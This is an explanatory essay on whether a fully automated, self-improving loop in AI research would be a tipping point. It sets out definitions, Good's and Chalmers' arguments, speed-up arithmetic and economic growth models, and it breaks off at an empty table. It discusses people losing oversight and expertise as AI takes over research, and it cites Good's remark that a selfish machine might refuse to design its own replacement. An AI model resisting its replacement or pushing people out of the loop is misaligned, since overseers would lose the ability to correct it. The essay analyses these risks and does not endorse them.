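# Would a closed self-improving loop in AI development be a tipping point? The arguments, the evidence and the idea of autonomous technology

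## What a closed loop in AI development would be

A closed loop in AI development is a process in which AI systems design, build and test their own successors, with no step that needs a person. A successor may be a new model or a modified version of the old one. No company has disclosed such a process. No publicly known system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the American policy institute RAND. But AI systems already do some of the work, writing most of the new code at several of the companies that build them.

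The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Most people now call it recursive self-improvement, or RSI. They are mostly interested in how fast AI would improve. Until recently people did all the research that makes AI better, and it takes decades to raise and train new researchers. If AI systems did that research instead, each improved system would be better at developing the next one. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether AI progress would then differ in kind from progress in other technologies. Some of the disagreement arises because people use "closed loop", "RSI" and "tipping point" to mean several things that need not happen together.

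### From one model to the next

Companies publish little about how they make frontier models, the most capable models of their time, so a smaller, fully documented model is a better example. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) describes a model with 7.39 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers at Zhongguancun Academy in China built it from scratch, and AI agents did much of the routine work. An agent is a model with tools that let it act, check the result and act again.

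The work starts when somebody chooses a question. The ZGCM Team, for example, asked whether a small model could make up for what it cannot memorise by reasoning at length and looking things up. An AI that took over this step would have to decide which question deserves months of work and a large share of the hardware, which is a different skill from answering one well. According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own AI-assisted work, its Claude models can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but a large gap remains in choosing goals.

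Next, people propose how the model should be structured and how it should learn. The ZGCM Team compared six versions of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate each piece of text to what came before. To do this step, an AI would have to come up with the candidates as well as choose among them. People then turn the ideas into code. An AI version of this step already exists, in which a researcher describes what a program should do and an agent writes, runs and repairs it.

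Researchers cannot test every idea at full size, so they run small trials. The team gave each attention design a short training run on 10 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and searched for a good mixture of data with a model about a twenty-fifth the size of the final one. To take over experimentation, AI has to start the jobs, read the logs, work out why a run failed and choose the next trial. The ZGCM agents could do much of this without human intervention. They also prepared data, writing and running scripts to filter the text and checking the results against quality requirements. In a closed loop, AI would also set those requirements.

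The long training run, or pre-training, is oddly the step with the least left to automate. The model processes trillions of tokens (about 4.2 trillion for ZGCM-1) and learns to predict each next one. Computers do this by themselves while people watch for faults. An AI that took over the watching would not thereby make the run any shorter, and at the frontier a run can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

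Later training turns the raw model into something useful. The team trained ZGCM-1 on another 600 billion tokens, using longer and longer documents, and then on worked examples. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. For AI to do this step, it has to write the problems and worked examples and, most importantly, supply the score, which defines what counts as better.

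The next stage is evaluation, for which the ZGCM Team used public benchmarks and its own set of 2,503 small probes, which takes two or three minutes to run. Running tests hardly needs people any more, but this project still needed them to decide what to test. AI helped write the probes, and researchers audited them and approved which ones went in.

Last, somebody decides whether to release the model, scale it up or start the next one. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls such go/no-go decisions "authorization" and lists them separately from setting the direction of research, executing the work and reviewing it. The loop closes when AI does all four and its own decision starts the next round.

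Nine of ZGCM-1's main contributors rated how independently AI had worked on eleven kinds of task. The team settled on level four of five for running experiments and for deployment, meaning that AI plans and carries out the work within objectives that people define. It settled on level two for architecture and learning algorithms, where AI follows a procedure that people specify. Only one of the 99 individual ratings reached level five. These are a small team's opinions of its own project, so they are weak evidence about the leading companies. They do fit what AI researchers told Owen (2024) two years earlier for *Automation of AI R&D*, that engineering would be easier to automate than having ideas. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has since drawn up a much more detailed list of over sixty tasks, each with a rating from 0 to 5. According to a summary by the website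 Envisioning, the tasks fall under Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. A single task that still needs a person keeps the loop open, even if the average rating across such a list is high.

Some successors skip most of these steps. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes a slower loop, which changes the model's parameters, from a faster one, which changes only the software around the model (its instructions, memory and tools). An agent can rewrite its own instructions in an afternoon, but whether a long series of such edits could match the gains from a new training run is a separate question. A claim about "self-improving AI" may refer to either loop.

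### What it would mean for AI to get better

Nearly every argument about the loop involves compute and algorithmic efficiency. Compute is the hardware and running time that developers use to train models, run them and test research ideas. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) offer a simple measure of it, which is how much less training a developer needs today to match the quality of text prediction that GPT-2 reached in 2019. They put the reduction from 2019 to 2026 at a factor of 700, or roughly 2.5 a year. Such gains often come from mundane changes. The ZGCM Team estimates that four changes to design, number format and training method, worth factors of 1.4, 1.5, 1.8 and 1.1, together cut the time to reach a given prediction quality by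 a factor of about 4.2.

Capability, the third quantity, is what the finished model can do, and it is the hardest to measure. Single benchmarks stop being informative once models score close to full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks through item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions together. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this puts models and benchmarks on one scale even when no model has taken every test. The evaluation organisation METR instead uses a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. Points on the Epoch index have no natural unit, so steady growth in points and a time horizon that keeps doubling can describe the same progress. Anyone who says that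 AI is speeding up therefore has to specify the scale.

Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic efficiency could also accelerate without capability accelerating, for instance if models ran into a hard ceiling. A loop that kept making training cheaper would then save a lot of money but do little to improve AI products.

### Degrees of closure

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted them first by what the system improves. In 393 papers it is the system's behaviour in use, such as a draft answer or the agent's own instructions. In 340 the system trains on data or rewards that it generated. Another 318 concern the evaluator, meaning whatever judges one version better than another, and 139 concern AI doing AI research. (The remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety.)

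Chen and colleagues then asked who validates the improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human "on the loop", an automatic check such as a test suite or a proof checker determines whether a change is accepted, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Almost everything in the survey has a human on the loop and is what they call bounded self-refinement, in which the system improves by the standard of a fixed external evaluator. Open-ended self-improvement, where the system also changes the standard, is rare in the literature.

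The survey's sample favours recent and active topics, one person did the sorting, and it covers work inside the leading companies only where they have published it. It can therefore support claims about published research, but not about how closed the most advanced loops are.

The word "closed" can also describe loops in which people still make some of the decisions. By the survey's criterion, a program that edits its own instructions and keeps whatever scores higher on a fixed test runs a closed loop, even though people chose the model, the test and the purpose. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) places "closed-loop autonomy" at only level three of its six-level scale, for systems that run and interpret experiments within a question set in advance. A closed loop in AI development requires much more, because its steps include choosing the question and authorising the next round.

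Pistillo and colleagues consider the handover complete only when AI agents have both the capability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions. A company could have systems able to do everything and still keep a person in charge, because the law requires it or because its directors are more comfortable that way. A person can also be formally part of the process while contributing nothing it needs, for example by signing whatever the agents propose. The loop may also close in one line of research first, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that a company-wide average may hide an area where AI already leads every task.

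### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Sarma and colleagues say recursive self-improvement (RSI) begins when AI systems start contributing to their own improvement, so by their definition some of it already exists. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says this has not happened. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 114 studies that ran and tested an improvement loop, and in 90 of them the researchers called their own loop or system RSI. A high share was to be expected, because the search covered only papers with the phrase or a close variant in the title or abstract, but it still shows that readers can learn little from the label.

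Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, find that the term "RSI" is used so inconsistently that they define narrower terms. These help distinguish three claims that people tend to merge under that name.

One claim is that AI does all the work. Their nearest term for this is "automatability", which means that AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. Like Pistillo and colleagues, they distinguish this from actual automation, since companies might keep employing people anyway.

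A different claim is that AI progress speeds itself up, with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the growth rate to rise as the technology improves. For example, a fixed staff with fixed hardware would meet this definition if it improved its systems by 10 per cent one year, 12 per cent the next and 15 per cent the year after. A steady 10 per cent every year would not qualify, because growth would be exponential but its rate would stay constant.

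The claim that capability explodes is stronger still, and writers differ on how strong. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which is a property of a mathematical model and is less confusingly called singular growth. Chan and colleagues use it to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, which could happen and then stop at a finite level.

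Good went straight from the first claim to the last. Cunningham and colleagues object that a fully automated process may still slow down if new ideas become harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform from the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Closing the loop means that the share reaches 100 per cent, but this does not determine how much research the available hardware then produces.

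AI development can speed up without a closed loop. According to the website Globaia, METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 found that progress had sped up mainly because AI was assisting researchers. Even self-sustaining acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, holds the number of human researchers constant but does not require it to be zero.

### Three senses of "tipping point"

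In ordinary use, a tipping point is a point past which a change keeps itself going. In AI development, it may refer to the point at which the pace of progress starts to rise without companies adding researchers and hardware, which they previously had to do just to hold the pace. This is the same thing as self-sustaining acceleration. It may not last, because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, the strength of the feedback can change as the technology advances. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance.

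Other writers mean a change that is hard to reverse, which could happen without growth accelerating. Pistillo and colleagues describe the pressure to automate the remaining human steps. Once AI does most of the work, those steps hold up the rest, so keeping each one sacrifices more speed than keeping the last, and no company wants to give a rival an early lead that might become permanent. Chan and colleagues add that people who take less part in the research could lose the expertise they need to find and fix its problems. A company might run an automated loop at a steady pace for ten years and then discover that none of its staff could do the work themselves.

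The phrase can also mean the point after which people no longer direct the process. In this sense, speed matters less than who sets the aims and who can refuse the next step. Progress might accelerate sharply while people kept both powers, or it might continue slowly in a direction nobody chose. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes separate measures of how much of the research AI does, how this affects the pace of progress and how it affects oversight, which is sensible if the three can change independently.

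A closed loop has no step that needs a person, but a person may still be able to step in. One can imagine a loop that closes without passing a tipping point in any of these senses. For example, a company might give its agents a goal and let them build a new model every year. The gains shrink with each round, the staff keep up their skills, and the directors shut the loop down when the electricity costs more than the improvement is worth.

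## The view that closing the loop is itself the tipping point

On this view, AI progress changes in kind once no step of the research needs a human. While people do part of the research, its pace depends partly on how many researchers there are and how quickly they work, and neither changes much from year to year. Once the loop closes, the research improves everything that carries it out. The argument comes from I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs and made the argument at least three times.

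### Good's argument

Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, proposed having a good enough machine design a better one, and predicted that an "explosion" would "clearly" follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow. He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then a baby Newton for slightly more money. They would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. By "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had yet happened in any science. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

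The version that people still quote is the one that Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compressed into a single paragraph. (Many writers date the paper to 1965.) It runs roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
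3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's reasoning is hard to dispute up to the claim that the machine would design better machines. By definition, it would be better than people at every intellectual task, including designing machines. If people built it, then a machine beyond anything people could build would also be an improvement on it. But an explosion requires another premise, which Good did not write down, that each machine improves on the last by enough, and soon enough, for the series to take off. The word "unquestionably" rests on that premise alone. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 1 per cent better, which designs one that is half a per cent better, and so on. The first three lines of the argument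 would still be true, but there would be no explosion. The same holds if every new design takes thirty years.

Good's definition also implies that the loop closes all at once. His machine surpasses people at every intellectual task, so it can take over all of AI research on the day it arrives. Real systems became good at programming well before they became good at choosing what to work on, so the loop closes one step at a time. This raises the question of whether the last step is special, which Good did not have to consider.

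### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers made the unstated premise explicit. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) argues that there will be AI as intelligent as an average human, that this will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that this in turn will lead to superintelligence, which he puts at least as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse. He is much more cautious than Good about timing, expecting human-level AI within centuries and allowing decades for each later stage. He also makes every stage conditional on there being no "defeaters", such as a disaster, a decision to prevent the research, or a lack of motivation to continue. Good had raised that last possibility in 1962, when he remarked that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement.

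Chalmers restates Good's argument for the step from greater-than-human AI to superintelligence as a mathematical induction. The first AI that is more intelligent than its creator exceeds it by some amount, δ. If that AI and each of its successors can build a system more intelligent than itself by at least δ, enough steps add up to superintelligence. Each step depends on an assumption Chalmers names the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls it the "most crucial assumption in the argument".

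If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers considers the possibility that the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting point, even though the loop is still closed. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not better designers.

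A stranger difficulty is that the thesis depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, the argument can fail even though nothing about the machines has changed. Chalmers replies that the scale has to agree reasonably well with what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, which seems fair, although it leaves the size of a "proportionate" gain rather vague. He also offers a version that doesn't require general intelligence, only a capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, and a link between that capacity and the abilities people care about. This version suits AI development better than Good's original does, since a company only needs a machine that is better at building the next one, not one that surpasses people at everything.

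None of this settles how fast the process goes. To get "soon after", Chalmers adds a separate premise that such systems will run on hardware much faster than our own. He also describes a "speed explosion", an argument from the 1980s and 1990s that is logically independent of the one about intelligence. Suppose chip designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Human designers will take two years over every doubling, however fast the chips become. If the designers are AI systems running on those chips, the second doubling takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers notes that physics rules out infinite doublings, but the example still shows why it might matter whether humans or AI systems do the designing.

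### Improving the improver

According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, defined recursive self-improvement as the kind that expands a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on some task. An agent that makes its own code a little faster every week would not meet this definition unless it also got better at finding ways to make code faster. The entry on *recursive self improvement* in the LessWrong forum's wiki describes ordinary self-improvement as a linear succession of gains and the recursive kind as one in which each step yields exponentially more than the last. But recursive improvement need not accelerate in this way, because the remaining gains may be getting harder to find at the same time.

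Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, acknowledges that many people have questioned whether Good's intelligence explosion is "unquestionable". He argues that the answer depends on the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much thinking ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He bases his case for high returns on human history. Agriculture, science and computers all helped people to discover more, but nobody could use those gains to build a larger brain, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms. An AI could make all of those improvements to itself, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than any in human history.

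He illustrates the idea of returns with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he insists that he is not arguing by analogy. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, just above the one needed to sustain the reaction, and the reactor's output doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Human researchers are a bit like the late neutrons, in that a loop might already be able to sustain itself but still run slowly because it has to wait for people.

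According to a summary of his 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky takes the starker view that a self-improving process should either flatline or "FOOM" (improve explosively), with very little chance of anything in between. Zhang and colleagues report that most autonomous self-improvement loops do level off quickly, some after only a few rounds. However, even the most sophisticated of these systems rely on benchmarks and criteria that people designed, so they are poor evidence about a loop with no people in it.

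### Researchers as the slow-growing input

*Against the singularity hypothesis* points out that anyone who predicts a singularity has to specify which quantity will accelerate. Good and Chalmers chose intelligence, which nobody can measure well. In September 2026 Chan and colleagues made the argument more practical by counting researchers instead. The group of 22 includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that are trying to automate AI research.

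They concentrate on software because a company can put an improved system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction. As AI gets better and faster at research, the effective workforce grows, which in turn produces better AI. Other technologies have had similar loops. Better chips, for example, have long powered better tools for designing chips. But they argue that this loop may be different because of how much of the work AI does. The more AI substitutes for people, the more of the process each software advance speeds up.

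Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers on its current hardware, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for a tenfold error either way.

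The estimate assumes that AI has reached expert level and costs no more to run than it does now. It also assumes that the developer uses all its capacity for running models, leaving none for customers. But the estimate is fairly robust for its purpose, since it would still be 200,000 if a day of expert research took a hundred times as many tokens.

With full automation, the workforce would also grow 100-fold in months or years, even at the current pace of efficiency gains, according to Chan and colleagues. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much, at about 7 per cent a year. For AI, Chan and colleagues cite the price of running a model at a fixed level of capability, which has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a 100-fold expansion would take between eight months and two years. It would take longer through software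 alone, because cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall in price.

How much faster AI would improve is much less certain. Chan and colleagues argue that progress would slow dramatically if there were only a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. It probably would, but a tenfold increase in researchers or their speed need not have as large an effect. A restaurant with ten cooks would serve far fewer meals if it lost nine of them, but hiring ninety more would not increase its output tenfold, because it would run out of stoves. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that diminishing returns, scarce compute and slow training runs, among other things, could hold the loop back, and they claim only that an intelligence explosion could happen.

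### What the last human step is worth

Their argument gives a reason to think automation matters, but not yet a reason to think the final step matters more than the ones before it. The usual explanation is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, with tasks done one after another. If AI does 90 days of that work instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so it can be at most 10 times faster. If people do only one day of the work, the limit is 100 times, and if they do none, this limit disappears.

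AI does not work in no time at all, however. If people keep a share *h* of the work and AI does the rest *s* times as fast as they would, the speed-up is 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*). The results look like this:

| Share of the work left to people | AI 5 times as fast | AI 20 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast | Limit set by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
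| 1% | 4.8 | 17 | 91 | 100 |
| None | 5 | 20 | 1,000 | None |

Closing the loop raises the pace abruptly only if AI is already much faster than people. If AI is 20 times as fast, cutting the human share of the work from 1 per cent to zero raises the overall speed-up only from about 17 to 20. If AI is 1,000 times as fast, the same change raises it from about 91 to 1,000. In general, removing the last human share multiplies the pace by 1 + *h*(*s* − 1), where *h* is that share and *s* is how many times as fast as people AI is. When people do 1 per cent of the work, AI has to be about 100 times as fast as they are for closing the loop to double the pace.

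The human step also affects how much each later improvement raises the overall pace, which matters more for a loop than the size of any single jump. Suppose AI is already 1,000 times as fast and then doubles its speed. The overall pace doubles if people do none of the work, but rises by only about 5 per cent if they do 1 per cent of it. When AI is only 20 times as fast, doubling its speed raises the pace by about 70 per cent with the same human step in place. The human step therefore weakens the feedback more as AI gets faster.

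AI may be very fast at everything else by the time the loop closes, because the last step it takes over will presumably be the hardest for AI. But for the same reason, it may be slow at that step at first. If it chooses research directions only twice as fast as people do, while doing everything else 1,000 times as fast, the overall speed-up rises from 91 to only about 167. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are strictly sequential. People can review one experiment while agents run the next, so the human share slows the work less than the table suggests.

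### What AI researchers expect

Many people who work on AI find the general idea plausible. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, most of them doctoral students, and the remaining five came from other companies or non-profit organisations.

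Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, from AI that speeds up programming to AI that does research by itself. One academic said that at full automation "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would try to remove people by any means. All but two were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research, and 20 named such automation among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about when it would happen and what governments should do. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see unpublished results, but their careers and often their shares depend on the technology, so it is hard to know which group to trust more.

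We cannot infer from this sample what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to be interviewed. They found some through papers on the subject or related workshops and the rest through personal contacts and recommendations, although they did ask for people who disagreed. The interviewers also gave participants a definition of an intelligence explosion in which the process, past a certain point, is "self-sustaining and no longer requires human intervention". This definition combines acceleration with the end of human intervention, which could happen separately, so we cannot tell from the answers whether researchers think closing the loop itself causes the acceleration.

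### If some human step always remains

A common objection is that the loop will never close, because somebody will always have to choose the problems, approve the release or answer for the result. That may be true, but it would do little to prevent a large speed-up. If people still do one day's work in every thousand and AI does the rest 20 times as fast as they would, the work as a whole goes 19.6 times as fast. The objection is a stronger argument against the idea that closure is the decisive moment, since nearly all of the acceleration could arrive with a person still in the loop.

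Anthropic responds to the version of the objection that says choosing problems matters most. It argues that big new ideas in AI come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if its models never develop good judgement about research, people could focus on the few per cent of the work that sets direction, and each person would direct far more work. By the formula above, the speed-up could be at most 100 times if people did 1 per cent of the work and about 11 times if they did 9 per cent, so research could accelerate greatly while the loop was still open.

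Anthropic also suspects that judgement is another skill that AI will learn. Its staff took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked various models for a better next step. In April 2026 the best model's suggestion beat the human's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent the previous November. But the comparison used only moments at which the person had room to improve, and another copy of Claude judged the results. Picking a better next step in a session that has gone wrong is also a much narrower task than deciding what a laboratory should study for a year.

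The objection is stronger when the human step takes a fixed time in every round. If directors need a week to approve each successor, there can be at most 52 successors a year, however fast the AI works (though each could be a larger improvement than the last). Code review can also limit the pace because, as Anthropic notes, people may not be able to read code as fast as AI writes it. Whether companies keep such steps depends on how much speed they lose by doing so. If AI works 20 times as fast as people, a company that leaves people 1 per cent of the work loses about a sixth of its possible pace, and if AI works 1,000 times as fast, the company loses more than nine-tenths.

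## The view that the tipping point is the strength of the feedback

On this view, the tipping point depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the next. Progress speeds up by itself if each gain makes the next come faster, whether or not people still do some of the work, but slows down if each gain adds too little, even when AI does everything. Good skipped over this difference in his argument, and Cunningham and colleagues use economic models to work out when an explosion would follow.

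The existence of a loop tells us very little about how fast AI will improve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". It splits the loop into two links: better AI makes research more productive, and more productive research makes better AI. Either link can fail, because a model may improve at general tasks without improving at the ones that limit research, and a laboratory may produce more research without getting better models out of it.

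### Elasticity and the Jones model

Economists measure the strength of a link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent and everything else stays the same. If 1 per cent more fertiliser gives 0.3 per cent more wheat, the elasticity is 0.3. Elasticities multiply along a chain, so if 1 per cent more wheat gives 0.5 per cent more bread, 1 per cent more fertiliser gives 0.15 per cent more bread.

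Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In their version, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is the amount of research labour and Ȧ is how much *A* improves per unit of time:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ (delta) is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, reflects the losses when many researchers work at once, duplicating each other's work and spending time coordinating. If λ is 0.7, doubling the staff makes improvement only 62 per cent faster. The exponent β (beta) reflects ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same staff can improve efficiency at only half the earlier percentage rate once it has quadrupled.

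With a fixed staff and β above zero, growth therefore slows. The percentage growth rate would rise only if a 1 per cent higher *A* raised Ȧ by more than 1 per cent. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this elasticity has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which have kept up their progress by putting ever more effort into research.

### The core loop

AI gives efficiency a further way to affect itself. A more efficient algorithm yields a more capable model from the same training compute, and a more capable model does more of the research that finds the next algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. Its strength is the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency, multiplied by the elasticity of improvement with respect to capability. They add this to the direct effect from the Jones model, 1 − β, which still applies.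 Progress in efficiency sustains its own acceleration if the total is more than 1.

Suppose that β is 0.5, so the direct effect is also 0.5, and that 1 per cent more efficiency gives 0.8 per cent more capability, which makes improvement 0.4 per cent faster. The total is 0.9, so growth slows. Now suppose that models become more useful to researchers, and the same 0.8 per cent of extra capability makes improvement 0.56 per cent faster. The total is 1.06, so growth speeds up. The same researchers are at work in both cases, and the only difference is how much a better model helps them.

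Only capabilities that help with AI research count towards this total. The condition would still hold if a company's systems kept getting better at optimising code but hardly improved at anything its customers want. Feedback may also come by other routes. Better AI brings in money, which buys more hardware and data, which make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar condition for this larger system, which could accelerate even if the loop through algorithms were too weak by itself.

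An apparent takeoff may turn out to be what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", because the elasticities can change. Suppose training consists of two procedures that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Doubling the efficiency of that procedure cuts the total compute by a quarter. Doubling it again saves only another eighth of the original compute, and the total saving can never exceed half. The feedback weakens until AI also learns to improve the other procedure.

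### The growth exponent of a fully automated loop

The condition becomes simpler if AI does all the research and the amount of compute stays fixed. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives it by replacing human labour with AI labour. Let *K* be the compute available for running AI researchers, and let *A* be the efficiency with which they run, so that doubling *A* doubles the number of them on the same hardware. Labour is then *K* × *A*, and the Jones equation becomes:

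Ȧ = δ × (K × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × K^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Everything except the last factor is constant, so the rate of improvement is proportional to *A* raised to the power *p*, where *p* = 1 + λ − β is the growth exponent. Cunningham and colleagues' sum gives the same answer, since the direct effect is 1 − β and the path through AI labour adds λ. Growth accelerates if *p* is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. For this to happen, the extra AI researchers from each gain must more than make up for the extra difficulty of the next gain.

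Ord writes this exponent as *r*, which can be confusing because Chan and colleagues and most others use *r* for the returns to research effort, λ/β. The two numbers differ but cross 1 at the same point. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, *p* is 1.2 and *r* is 1.4. If β is 0.9 instead, *p* is 0.8 and *r* is about 0.78. The advantage of *r* is that it doesn't depend on the units used to measure progress. If researchers reported the square of *A* instead of *A*, *p* would move halfway towards 1 and *r* would stay the same.

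The exponent determines how long each doubling takes compared with the one before, namely 2^(1−p) times as long. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the later ones go as follows:

| Growth exponent *p* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Total for a 32-fold gain | Total for a 1,024-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 years | 3.5 years | 6.7 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
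| 1.2 | 0.87 years | 0.29 years | 3.9 years | 5.8 years |

The three loops are hard to tell apart at first. After two doublings, the accelerating loop is less than two months ahead of the steady one, and ordinary variation from year to year could easily hide that. By the tenth doubling it takes three and a half months over what takes the slowing loop three and a half years. (On paper, the loop with *p* at 1.2 even reaches infinite efficiency after 7.7 years, but Ord argues that real loops cannot go round fast enough for that.)

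The calculation assumes that AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. Ord therefore calls it a model of a "labour explosion" and suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was more effective. The intelligence explosion Good described therefore lacks a proper model.

### Recursive criticality

The Jones model treats feedback as instant and β as constant. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) drops both assumptions. He measures capability by how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, and asks what happens to a small extra gain as it passes through the development process.

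The answer depends on three quantities. The first is the potential boost, which is how much more productive research would become if developers could use everything the better AI produced. The second is the fraction of that boost that survives testing, integration, training and deployment. Burtsev calls this "operational closure", although it has little to do with whether people are present. It can be higher in a laboratory where people check AI's work quickly and well than in a fully autonomous one where most of the output fails its tests. The third is hardening, the rate at which research becomes less productive as the remaining problems get harder.

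Burtsev multiplies the boost by the fraction that survives and divides by the hardening to get what he calls a recursive reproduction number. Suppose a gain in capability could make research 6 per cent more productive, half of that boost survives, and the harder problems that remain make research 2 per cent less productive. The number is then 3 divided by 2, or 1.5. Above 1, the effects of a small gain grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. The number reduces to λ/β, the *r* of the simpler model, if AI does all the work, the whole boost survives and there is no delay.

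The delay is the time an improvement takes to make later research more productive. It limits how fast gains grow but does not affect whether they grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, an extra gain cannot grow by more than 50 per cent every six months, however much research a company does. More staff and hardware speed up progress, but in the simplest version of the model they do not change the reproduction number, because a laboratory that works faster also reaches the hard problems sooner. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that a loop has passed the threshold, and progress may look ordinary when a loop has just passed it.

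Burtsev illustrates this with a model that places AI on a scale from 0, its level in 2026, to 1, the limit of the current research paradigm. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many kinds of work, is at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is at 0.8. Without feedback, the model reaches AGI in 2050, roughly in line with some surveys of experts. Burtsev then runs it with four strengths of feedback and a delay of half a year. The peak values below follow from his formula.

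| Strength of feedback | Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
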